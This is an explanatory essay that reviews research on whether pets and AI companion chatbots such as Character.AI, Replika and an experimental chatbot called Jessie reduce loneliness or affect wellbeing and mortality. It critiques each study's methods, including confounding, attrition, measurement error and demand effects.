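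*Living with Companion Animals, Physical Activity and Mortality* (Gillum and Obisesan, 2010) shows how easily such a result can reverse after adjustment. The study used a national survey of Americans aged 40 and over, whom researchers had followed for an average of eight and a half years. Before any adjustment, people who lived with a dog died at 0.69 times the rate of people without pets. After adjustment for age, sex and race alone, the ratio was 1.25, so the dog owners appeared to be at greater risk. Age accounts for much of the change, since 27% of people without pets were over 70, compared with 13% of people with dogs. After further adjustment for health, smoking and other risks, the ratio fell to 1.17 and was no longer statistically significant.

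A more recent study found lower mortality among dog owners even after careful adjustment. Taniguchi, Ikeuchi and Yong (2024), in *Dog, cat, bird, fish, and other pet ownership and mortality*, used a representative sample of 15,735 Australians who had answered questions about pets in 2018. By 2022, 377 of them had died. The researchers weighted people by their propensity scores and took account of income, housing, existing illnesses, ability to walk a kilometre and contact with friends. Dog owners' odds of dying were 0.77 times those of people without pets (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.99). In a population where 24 in 1,000 people die over four years, that would be about five fewer deaths per 1,000.

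One way to judge the result is to ask how strong a hidden difference would have to be to produce it. A standard formula in epidemiology gives the answer, which researchers call the E-value. For a ratio *R* below 1 it is:

E = 1/*R* + √(1/*R* × (1/*R* − 1))

With *R* = 0.77 this comes to about 1.9. An unmeasured trait could create the whole effect if it were 1.9 times as common among dog owners and made people 1.9 times less likely to die. That would be a fairly strong trait, given how much the researchers had already adjusted for. But the upper end of the interval is 0.99, and a trait with a strength of only 1.1 could move it to 1, making the result no longer statistically significant.

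Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that exercise explains part of the benefit. They measured exercise in 2017, the year before the survey asked about pets, so some active people may have bought dogs because they liked walking. The researchers found no clear link between mortality and owning cats, birds or fish. These pets provide company too, so if dogs do lengthen life, walking is a more likely reason than companionship. The Australian result is therefore little evidence that a chatbot would protect anyone's physical health.

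### A recent near-null result

Most studies of mortality do not measure whether owners feel better. In a paper published in July 2026, Marti and colleagues examined both wellbeing and health, using a representative 2021 survey of 2,328 Swiss adults. After adjusting for age, income, household size and other characteristics, they found no difference between pet owners and other people in loneliness, life satisfaction, psychological wellbeing, help from other people or visits to the doctor.

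The survey estimated the difference in loneliness quite precisely. On a scale from 1 to 5, owners were 0.01 points less lonely than non-owners, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 points less lonely to 0.09 points more. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction is unlikely.

Two differences did appear, both unfavorable to pet owners. Owners rated their general health slightly worse, by 0.08 points out of 5, and smoked slightly more. The paper reports the smoking difference as 0.19 extra cigarettes a day, but respondents had chosen among seven categories, from never having smoked to more than 40 cigarettes a day. The difference is therefore about a fifth of a category, which has no simple equivalent in cigarettes.

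The study's main weakness is its choice of measures. The researchers measured each outcome with a single question from a general survey, and some of the choices were odd. They measured life satisfaction by how far people felt that their actions were meaningless, and social support by how often someone helped them with household chores. A cat could make its owner much happier without affecting how often anyone helps with the chores. The loneliness question, which asked how often people felt isolated, was better, but it may not capture the comfort of having an animal in the house.

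The researchers could also have hidden a benefit by holding loneliness and psychological wellbeing constant when they compared owners' general health with other people's. If pets improved health by making people less lonely, comparing equally lonely people would hide that improvement. This probably made little difference here, because owners were no less lonely than other people.

### How a chatbot that does nothing can look harmful

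In most of these studies, the raw comparison made pets look more beneficial than they are, because people with homes, money and good health are more likely to have pets. A raw comparison may well make AI companions look less beneficial than they are, because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 300 are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others start using a chatbot, which has no effect on any of them.

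| | Use the chatbot | Do not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely beforehand | 150 | 150 |
| Not lonely beforehand | 70 | 630 |
| Total | 220 | 780 |
| Share who are lonely | 68% | 19% |

A survey taken a month later would find that 68% of users were lonely, compared with 19% of non-users. With 1,000 people, the difference would be overwhelmingly statistically significant. But if researchers knew who had been lonely beforehand, they could compare users with non-users who started out the same. Among the 300 people who started out lonely, users and non-users would be equally likely to be lonely at the time of the survey, and the same would be true among the other 700.

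The chatbot could even help many of its users and still look harmful. If a third of its 150 lonely users stopped being lonely because of it, 100 of its 220 users would still be lonely. That is 45%, more than twice the rate among non-users. It would have to help 108 of the 150 in this way before the rate among its users fell to that of non-users.

Differences in who chooses to use a chatbot can also make it appear beneficial when it has no effect. If sociable people who enjoy new technology were the first to try one, its users would be less lonely than average even if it had done nothing for them.

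Researchers can make the correction only if they know how lonely people were before they started using the chatbot. A survey that measures loneliness once, after months of use, doesn't provide that information. Adjusting for current loneliness instead doesn't work, because that is the outcome the chatbot is supposed to change.

### Character.AI users and their wellbeing

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), since published in the journal Nature Human Behaviour, is one of the most detailed surveys of AI companion users. The participants were 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters. All of them had used it for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. About a fifth (237 people) also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

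The researchers identified companionship in three ways. When people had to name one main reason for using chatbots, 12% chose companionship, and most of the others chose entertainment, productivity or curiosity. When they described their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The number of companion users in a study therefore depends heavily on how researchers identify them.

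Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing by averaging answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70 lower), after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but other figures in the same table suggest that the 0.48 is in questionnaire points, not standard deviations. For comparison, single people scored 0.47 lower than people with partners. The other two measures of companionship use were also associated with lower wellbeing, so the association does not depend on a single measure.

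In the survey as a whole, more intense chatbot use went with higher wellbeing. The researchers' intensity scale combined time spent with chatbots, the number of chatbots people used, and how attached they felt. The gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others widened as intensity rose, because heavy users with other main purposes felt better than light ones, while heavy companionship users felt about as well as light ones. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with wellbeing 0.30 points higher for people with other main purposes, but with almost no difference for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The widening gap therefore does not suggest that heavy companionship use is especially harmful.

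The result for self-disclosure, or how willing people were to tell the chatbot private things, is more worrying. An increase of one standard deviation in disclosure was associated with wellbeing 0.30 points lower among companionship users and 0.08 points higher among other users. But this difference, like the one for intensity, was significant only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using the chatbot, a group of about 130 people, and not when they used people's own descriptions.

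In the chat histories, 61% of conversations with a high level of disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more to disclose, so low wellbeing could lead to disclosure even if disclosure did no harm. A chatbot that responded badly could also make the distress worse, and the survey data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more. This is the kind of selection in the invented example, but it was weak here. Network size and the other background characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots this way. The researchers found no sign that companionship use made up for a small network, and they did not find that it was worse for people with small networks than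 for anyone else.

The university's own account of the study is less cautious. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, and that intense use among people with small social networks went with poor wellbeing. People with small networks did have lower wellbeing overall, but in the paper's regression on intensity and network size, more intense use among them went with higher wellbeing. For someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, a similar increase in intensity went with wellbeing 0.36 points higher, compared with 0.14 points for someone whose network was that much larger than average. These numbers are consistent with chatbots helping isolated people most, but they are no better as evidence of cause than the numbers that suggest harm.

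Zhang and colleagues state that their survey cannot establish causes. They adjusted for a few basic characteristics but not for income, mental health before using the app, or earlier loneliness. Propensity weighting could not have made up for this missing information.

The survey also included only current users, which can hide benefits as well as harms. If companions help some lonely people enough that they stop using them, the survey will miss those people, and the app will look worse than it is. The study had no group without chatbots either. It compared people who wanted company from Character.AI with people who mostly wanted something else from it, so it could not show whether the companionship users would have been happier with no chatbot.

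Even with these limits, the survey helps identify who needs attention. People who talk to a chatbot mainly for company and confide a great deal in it are more likely than other users to be struggling. A clinician or a company could act on that without knowing whether the chatbot caused their difficulties. Deciding whether to recommend the chatbot or warn against it requires knowing how people felt earlier and how they changed, which is why other researchers have followed Character.AI users for a year.

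## Following the same people over months

Researchers who survey the same people several times can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Upbringing, temperament and other traits that stay the same between surveys cannot explain a change in someone's answers, even if the researchers never measured them. Researchers can also see the order of events. If people were already lonely before they first used a chatbot, the chatbot did not start their loneliness.

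The cause of a change can still be unclear. Someone who moves from a flat to a house with a garden may get a dog the same month. If she is more cheerful half a year later, the reason could be the dog or the house. Researchers usually estimate how much new owners would have changed anyway by looking at people who got no companion over the same period. This helps account for things both groups lived through, such as the winter and the news, but not for the effect of moving house, since most of the comparison group did not move.

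### New owners in their first months

James Serpell, who studied animal behaviour, published an influential study of this kind in 1991. He compared people who had recently adopted an animal with people who had no pets. Undark reports that the new owners had fewer minor health problems afterwards. New dog owners also took more exercise. A systematic review, *The Relationship Between Attachment to Pets and Mental Health and Wellbeing*, describes a ten-month study, almost certainly Serpell's, in which new cat owners and new dog owners improved in physical and mental health over the first six months, while people without pets did not change.

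The scores of people without pets stayed steady, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But unlike the new owners, these people had not just decided to get a pet. People often adopt when their lives have recently settled down, and a hopeful new owner may pay less attention to a headache. Serpell later concluded that such research was "too difficult" and that its results would always be questionable.

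In *Companion dog acquisition and mental well-being*, Powell, Edwards and colleagues (2019) followed 17 people who got a dog, 29 who wanted one but waited until the study was over, and 25 who had no plans to get one. Loneliness fell among the new dog owners within three months and was still lower at eight months. The waiting group makes this a better comparison because its members also wanted a dog. However, the researchers didn't assign people to get a dog now or later, and those who got one sooner may have been the ones whose lives were ready for it.

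The groups were also very small, with 17 people in one and 29 in the other, so the standard error of the difference is √(1/17 + 1/29), or about 0.31 SD. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true effect would have to be about 0.85 SD, which is larger than most treatments for loneliness could be expected to produce. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce that figure, but it would still be large. The researchers also measured depression, anxiety and mood, so loneliness was one of several outcomes on which a difference could have appeared by chance.

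### Sixty-five households that gained a pet

People who visit a shelter to adopt an animal are not typical of everyone who ends up living with one. Mokos, Kubinyi and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being*, avoided this problem by using a survey that was not about pets. The survey, called the "Coronavirus study", drew its participants at random from a large Hungarian internet panel. 2,783 adults answered in March–April, May and September–October 2020. During those months, 65 of their households gained a pet (21 dogs, 28 cats and 16 other animals) and 75 lost one.

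Participants rated their sadness, anxiety and physical health, and answered the WHO-5 wellbeing index's five questions about the past week. Average wellbeing changed during the pandemic, so the researchers rescaled every score to show how far a person was above or below the average for that survey.

Overall, people whose households gained a pet fared no differently from people without pets on any measure. Differences appeared when the researchers analyzed each type of animal separately.

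| Change in household | Number | Change in wellbeing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gained a dog | 21 | Less active, less calm, less cheerful, lower WHO-5 total |
| Gained a cat | 28 | Less active |
| Gained another animal | 16 | More active |
| Lost a pet of any kind | 75 | No significant change |

Most of these results are fragile. Mokos and colleagues repeated each analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their participants to see how much the results depended on who was included. For dogs and cats, only the falls in activity held up at the usual 95% level. The researchers point out that 66% intervals for the dog owners' other losses excluded zero, but that would happen about a third of the time even if dogs had no effect. They also ran several sets of models on nine outcomes, so some results were likely to be significant by chance.

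The researchers did find a rise in cheerfulness when they compared only the last survey before a pet arrived with the first one after. The paper gives the increase as 2.09, which is too large to be in standard deviations like its other estimates. People rated their cheerfulness from 1 to 4, so the most anyone could gain was 3 points. If the SD was about 0.8 points, an increase of 2.09 SDs would mean the average person gained 1.7 points. Cheerfulness may have risen, but we can't use this figure to judge by how much.

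Mokos and colleagues conclude that a new pet gives people a short lift and that a dog then lowers their wellbeing. Only four people could show that sequence, because only they answered two surveys with a dog in the house. The other 17 of the 21 dogs arrived between the second and third surveys, so those participants answered just once after getting one. The early rise and the later fall therefore come largely from analysing the same answers in two ways.

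The study is more useful as a check on large effects. If a person's scores on neighbouring surveys correlate at 0.7, the change between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3), or 0.77 times that of the scores themselves. With 65 people, a simple before-and-after comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.27 SD. For the 21 dog households, the change would have to be about 0.47 SD to have the same chance of being detected. A big general improvement in the first months is therefore unlikely, at least in a pandemic, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

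Participants who lived with pets had also not necessarily wanted them. Only eight of the 65 participants whose households gained a pet lived alone, and in the other homes somebody else may have chosen the animal and looked after it. About a third of those who lost a dog and rated its importance had said it was not important to them, and a lost pet could have died or been given away. This makes the lack of any measurable grief less surprising.

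The first survey took place before people got their pets, so the researchers could also check for reverse causation. They found no sign that unhappy people were more likely to get a dog or a cat. People who got some other animal by May had been sadder and less active than people without pets, but there were only seven of them.

### Loneliness and chatbot use, four months apart

Reverse causation is a more serious concern with chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested both directions by surveying the same adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 (46%) completed all four surveys. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had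 used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation, company or advice on life decisions.

The usual tool for such data is a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

isolation now = *a* × isolation before + *b* × chatbot use before

chatbot use now = *c* × chatbot use before + *d* × isolation before

The terms *a* and *c* account for the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and heavy users to stay heavy users. The terms of interest are *b* and *d*, which relate each variable to the later value of the other. If *b* is positive, people who used chatbots more than others became more isolated than their earlier isolation would have predicted. If *d* is positive, isolated people later increased their use.

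Folk and Dunn found both patterns when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Elizabeth Dunn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a new habit is unlikely to shift it much in four months.

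Measurement error is another possible explanation. A single question measures loneliness imprecisely, so adjusting for someone's earlier answer only partly adjusts for how lonely they were. Chatbot use can then predict later answers just because lonelier people use chatbots more. Suppose that each person's true loneliness never changes and correlates at 0.3 with chatbot use, which has no effect on it. If 60% of the variation in answers reflects true loneliness and the rest is noise, *b* comes out at about 0.10, which would be highly significant in a sample of 2,000. With a better questionnaire, in which 90% of the variation reflects true loneliness, *b* falls to about 0.03. A false effect of this kind would look much like Folk and Dunn's result, clearest on the single question and faint on the broader scale.

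Some versions of the model avoid this error by measuring how far each person departs from their own average. They can still give misleading results when an event affects one variable before the other. A person who loses a job might start talking to a chatbot within weeks but feel cut off only months later, so the chatbot use would appear to have caused the feeling. Hedrih reports that Folk and Dunn took account of break-ups, new relationships, moves and new children, which covers some events of this kind but not job loss, illness or bereavement.

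Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and "urge caution" about strong conclusions. Their finding that lonelier people turned to chatbots deserves more confidence than their finding that chatbots then made people lonelier. The first appeared on both measures of loneliness and is easy to explain, whereas the second depends on one survey question.

### Character.AI users a year later

Much the same team that first surveyed Character.AI users surveyed them again about a year later. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 1,182 participants at the start and 439 at the follow-up, 108 of whom had stopped using the chatbots. The most intensive users at the start tended to remain intensive users, and they also came to use the chatbots more for company. According to the paper's subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction".

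How heavily people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing and use at the follow-up (−0.03 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). But people whose use at the follow-up was one standard deviation more intense than average were 0.08 SD lower in wellbeing than predicted from their first survey. The researchers multiplied this difference by the link between early and later use (0.42) to get an indirect effect of −0.03, which is the basis for saying that sustained use predicts lower wellbeing.

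For the second half of that chain, people reported their current chatbot use and wellbeing in the same survey, so someone whose year had gone badly might have turned to the chatbot as a result. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating what people's use might have been between the surveys. The link with wellbeing weakened as they moved the simulated date back towards the first survey. They are reassured that the link stayed negative throughout, but the simulated values were only blends of the two real measurements, so we cannot tell from them which change came first.

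The claim about human contact has the same weakness. The researchers asked only at the follow-up how much time per day participants had spent with other people in person over the past week. Heavier chatbot users spent less time with people (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives −0.02, so a large difference in chatbot use would go with a very small difference in wellbeing through time with others. Chatbots may take time that people would have spent with others, but the figures fit equally well if people who have few others to see use chatbots more. Low mood could also have led to both, because the researchers did not adjust for earlier wellbeing when they related chatbot use to time with other people. A deactivation experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

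Only 37% of the original participants came back, partly because of how they were recruited. The team found them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 60% were no longer active there a year later. Of the roughly 478 who could still be reached, 439 (about 92%) answered, so few people seem to have refused because of anything to do with Character.AI.

Those who returned had nevertheless started out with lower wellbeing and less intense chatbot use than those who did not, and they were more often single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey, which includes everyone, and 4.41 in the second, which includes only the less happy group who returned, so the difference can easily be mistaken for a steep decline.

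To allow for such differences, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers to the first survey. They then added to the main analysis a number that is larger for people who returned against the odds:

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the estimated chance of returning, *z* is the matching point on a bell curve, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. Someone with an 80% chance of returning gets a λ of 0.35, and someone with a 20% chance gets 1.40. A person who returns despite a low estimated chance probably has some unrecorded reason. If that reason also affects wellbeing, λ should account for its influence.

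The correction is most trustworthy when it uses a variable that affects whether people return but is not otherwise related to the outcome. The best candidate here is the number of tasks people had already completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who returned. But people who fill in many online surveys may also spend more time at home alone. There is some support for this in the results, because participants with a high λ, who had seemed unlikely to return, spent more time with other people. The correction is therefore least secure for human contact, which is central to the paper's argument.

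The effects are also small enough that the people who dropped out could change the result. Among those who returned, the link between intensity and wellbeing was −0.08. If it was about +0.05 among the 743 who dropped out, there would be no link in the whole group. Retention of 37% is enough to show that many heavy users are still heavy users a year later, but too low to establish an effect this small. Even full retention would not have shown that chatbots reduced people's contact with others or that this made them unhappy.

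### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Researchers can avoid losing participants by using records that already exist. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, collected posts from Reddit, a website of themed discussion forums. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and gathered everything those people had posted in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals. After the researchers matched people on earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, the study had 1,984 Replika users and between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group.

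The researchers then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, comparison group)

If lonely posts went from 3% to 4% among Replika users and from 3% to 3.5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked this by plotting the year before, and saw no sign that the groups were diverging.

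The researchers sorted the messages using software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide. Compared with all three groups, Replika users' posts shifted towards loneliness (by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points), depression (1.3 to 1.8) and suicidal thoughts (0.6 to 1.4). Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign. Other results depended on the comparison group. Replika users' posting rose relative to the voice assistant group but fell relative to the ChatGPT group.

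The raw changes make the result for loneliness look less alarming. Lonely language hardly rose among Replika users (0.03 on the paper's measure), while it fell in every comparison group (by 0.30 to 0.47). The estimated harm is therefore mostly an improvement that Replika users did not share, and matching may have produced part of that improvement. If Replika users generally write about loneliness more than ChatGPT users do, researchers have to match them with ChatGPT users whose posts were unusually lonely that year. Some of those people were having a bad year and will write more cheerfully the next year, whichever chatbot they use.

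The date each person started using Replika is also uncertain. The "before" period ended when they first posted in a Replika forum, but by then they might have been using the app for months. Joining the forum may also have coincided with a crisis, such as a bereavement. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such events.

It is harder to tell whether the language of posts measures wellbeing at all. The software was about 90% accurate at recognising the kinds of posts it was trained on, and earlier research has linked such signals to the use of mental health services on university campuses. This evidence supports using the signals to follow a large population whose habits stay much the same. But people who join a Replika forum have found a new place to talk about loneliness, and the study covered their whole posting history, apparently including what they wrote there. Someone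 who writes "I was so lonely before I met my Replika" is describing an improvement, but software that works from words and short phrases could well count the post as a sign of loneliness.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, who gave mixed accounts. One man had used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend and found that it helped. A young woman no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough for her. When the study appeared at a conference in 2026, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said, "We don't yet know what these systems are doing to us," according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026). Giving the same Reddit users a loneliness questionnaire before and after they took up the app would have shown whether the change in their writing reflected a change in how they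 felt.

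## Short experiments that measure relief within minutes or days

In short experiments, researchers can randomise who gets the companion instead of relying on people who chose one for themselves. Most people will agree to stroke a rabbit or talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, but few would let a researcher decide whether they own a dog.

### A tarantula, a rabbit and a turtle

Shiloh, Sorek and Terkel (2003), in *Reduction of state-anxiety by petting animals in a controlled laboratory experiment*, showed 58 people a tarantula and told them they might have to hold it. They randomly assigned each person to stroke a rabbit, a turtle, a toy rabbit or a toy turtle, or to a control group that stroked nothing. Participants rated their anxiety at the start, after seeing the tarantula, and at the end.

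Stroking a live animal reduced anxiety but stroking a toy did not, so the hand movement cannot explain the effect. Softness does not explain it either, because stroking either a rabbit or a hard-shelled turtle helped. The effect was not limited to animal lovers.

But each group had only 11 or 12 people. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the experiment may have missed a calming effect of the toys. The review *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* describes a larger experiment, in which 223 students patted either a dog or a dog-sized teddy bear while they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic. Those with the dog had lower blood pressure and less anxiety, though the difference in anxiety came mainly from students who were anxious by temperament. Another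 review, *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions*, cites an experiment in which an unfamiliar dog's presence during a stressful speech made no significant difference to male students' anxiety.

### Therapy dogs on a psychiatric ward

Gee, Townsend and colleagues (2025) tested loneliness directly in *A pilot randomized controlled trial to examine the impact of a therapy dog intervention*. They randomly assigned 60 psychiatric inpatients to 20 minutes a day with a dog and its handler, 20 minutes a day with the handler alone, or usual care, for three days. The handler-only group helps separate the effect of the dog from that of the friendly person who always comes with it. The patients were very lonely, averaging 57 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80. The students, nurses and older adults on whom researchers had validated the scale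 averaged 32 to 40, depending on the group.

Patients completed a six-item version of the scale before and after each session. Loneliness fell in all three groups, and it fell most with the dog. Patients in usual care had no visitor, so their improvement may have come from the researchers' attention or from answering the same questions twice in a short time. Without this group, the researchers might have attributed the whole decrease to the dog.

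Patients also marked how lonely they felt on a line from 0 to 100, and these ratings were less consistent. The ratings fell significantly after sessions with the dog and also in usual care, but not after sessions with the handler alone. From the first day of visits to the last, they fell significantly only in the group that saw the handler alone. Gee and colleagues suggest that the two scales measure different aspects of loneliness, but with 20 patients in each group, chance explains the results at least as well.

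The benefit mostly did not last. Between the day before the visits began and the day after they ended, the change in loneliness on the full 20-item scale did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.16). Patients who had a dog at home were an exception, but each group had only seven of them. Gee and colleagues describe the effects as "immediate and fleeting". They had planned to follow patients up after one and six months, but too few replied. An earlier trial of 42 older hospital patients by much the same team, *A pilot RCT to examine the impact of a therapy dog intervention* (2024), also found that the dog reduced loneliness only on the day of the visit.

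### A chatbot, a stranger and YouTube

The best-known experiments on AI companions are by Julian De Freitas's team. The working paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) first examines about 3,200 real conversations on the chatbot app Cleverbot. Users expressed loneliness in about 5% of them. The paper then analyses about 47,000 App Store reviews of five companion apps and ChatGPT. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app an average of 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 from the others.

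In To Vima, De Freitas interprets the reviews as showing that people who used the apps to reduce loneliness got more out of them. The working paper is more cautious, noting that lonely people may simply give higher ratings. ChatGPT and Replika also had nearly the same average rating (4.10 and 4.11), although ChatGPT's reviewers hardly ever mentioned loneliness.

The team's first experiment, in April 2023, used a chatbot called Jessie, which they built on a version of GPT-3 and instructed to be a talkative companion. They recruited people from a website for paid tasks and randomly assigned them to one of five activities for 15 minutes. Participants rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

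| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant, by text | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Scores fell by about 0.25 SD with the chatbot, which is small by the usual convention. De Freitas's newspaper article makes the fall sound much larger by reporting drops of 20 "percentage points" with the chatbot and 19 with a person. These figures are percentages of the starting score (the chatbot's drop of 6.8 points is 20% of 33.5).

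De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness as much as a person did. The averages were nearly identical, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from the chatbot being about 7 points worse than a person to about 6 points better. The person was also a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result is not evidence that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

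These numbers also do not establish the paper's claim that the chatbot did better than YouTube. The difference of 3.7 points has a standard error of about 2.4, so it is not statistically significant. Only the fall in the chatbot group was significant, but that does not show that the groups differ. A later experiment supports the claim better. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that distraction and self-disclosure alone do not explain the benefit. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar by De Freitas at a Thai business school, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube or journaling did.

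The first experiment also lost 305 of its 601 recruits, who failed a confusingly worded comprehension question, though De Freitas and colleagues say the results hold with these people included. A more basic problem is that only 37% of the group whose chatbot posed as a person believed the deception, and the researchers dropped the rest. Those who believed it may have been more trusting or had a better conversation, so they are no longer a random sample, and their larger fall in loneliness is weak evidence that believing one is talking to a person helps.

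Participants had also predicted how they would feel afterwards. On a combined scale of loneliness and disconnection, those who used the chatbot expected to score 43.6 but scored 34.5, while those who used YouTube expected to score 45.1 but scored 36.8. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people underestimate chatbots, which might discourage them from trying one. Since people underestimated YouTube almost as much, the error is probably not specific to AI.

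### A week of daily sessions

In April 2024 the team asked one group to talk to an improved Jessie, now built on GPT-4, for 15 minutes a day for a week. A control group only reported its loneliness once a day. A third group predicted on the first day how a week with the chatbot would affect them. The analysis covers 922 people, but 246 of them only made predictions. The other 676 completed all seven days, 314 of them with the chatbot.

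Average loneliness fell by 16% within a session, from 36.6 before to 30.7 after, a difference of 5.9 points or 0.20 SD. De Freitas's newspaper article mistakenly gives this as a fall of 16 percentage points over the week, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

After their sessions, chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. The difference narrowly missed significance on two other days and was clearly not significant on the remaining day. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), probably because taking part required 20 minutes a day instead of one or two. The results were similar when the researchers included people who had dropped out.

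The evidence that people underestimate chatbots was weaker this time. Loneliness fell by 5.9 points on average, while the prediction group had expected a fall of 4.4. The difference was not significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.17). The paper also reports a significant result (p = 0.003), but that test treated each person's seven answers as if they came from seven different people.

### Feeling heard

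To find out why the chatbot helped, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three versions. One was Jessie, the friendly companion. Another was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but showed no emotion. The third could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the limited chatbot.

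Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". On this measure of feeling heard, the companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the companion's advantage came from feeling heard:

part explained = difference in feeling heard × extra relief per point of feeling heard

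The companion scored 45.8 points higher than the assistant on feeling heard, and each extra point was associated with about 0.13 points more relief. Multiplying the two gives 6.1 points, nearly all of the companion's 6.6-point advantage in relief. The researchers also estimated how much of the advantage came from the chatbot's competence, such as its ability to keep track of the conversation. The published estimates are 2.7 points for the comparison with the assistant and 1.2 for the limited chatbot, but these appear to be swapped, since participants rated the limited chatbot as much less competent. If so, feeling heard accounted for about five times as much of the advantage as competence did in the comparison with the assistant, and about three times as much in the comparison with the limited chatbot.

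The researchers randomised which chatbot people used, so the companion's manner did cause more relief than the assistant's. They did not randomise whether people felt heard, which participants rated after the conversation, alongside their loneliness. Someone who had cheered up for another reason might have rated the chatbot as more understanding. Feeling heard is a plausible explanation for the benefit, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the benefit itself.

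### Participants can guess what the researchers hope to find

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is about and adjust their answers to fit. It is hard to prevent in research on companions, because people know whether they are stroking a dog or talking to a caring chatbot. In the week-long study, participants had to confirm that the questions were about loneliness, not joint pain or nutritional advice. The researchers excluded anyone who got this or another simple question wrong, so everyone they analysed knew the topic. Participants who wanted to be helpful could easily have shifted their ratings by 6 points out of 100.

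One of the team's experiments reduces this worry. They assigned 713 people to the companion or the limited chatbot and asked about loneliness only afterwards, so participants had no earlier answer to compare with and less reason to think about loneliness during the conversation. Loneliness averaged 25.6 in the companion group and 36.9 in the other group, a difference of 0.40 SD. The limited chatbot does not seem to have made people lonelier, because 36.9 is close to what participants in the previous experiment reported before talking to any chatbot. Some participants could still have guessed the purpose when they saw the loneliness questions, but a demand effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

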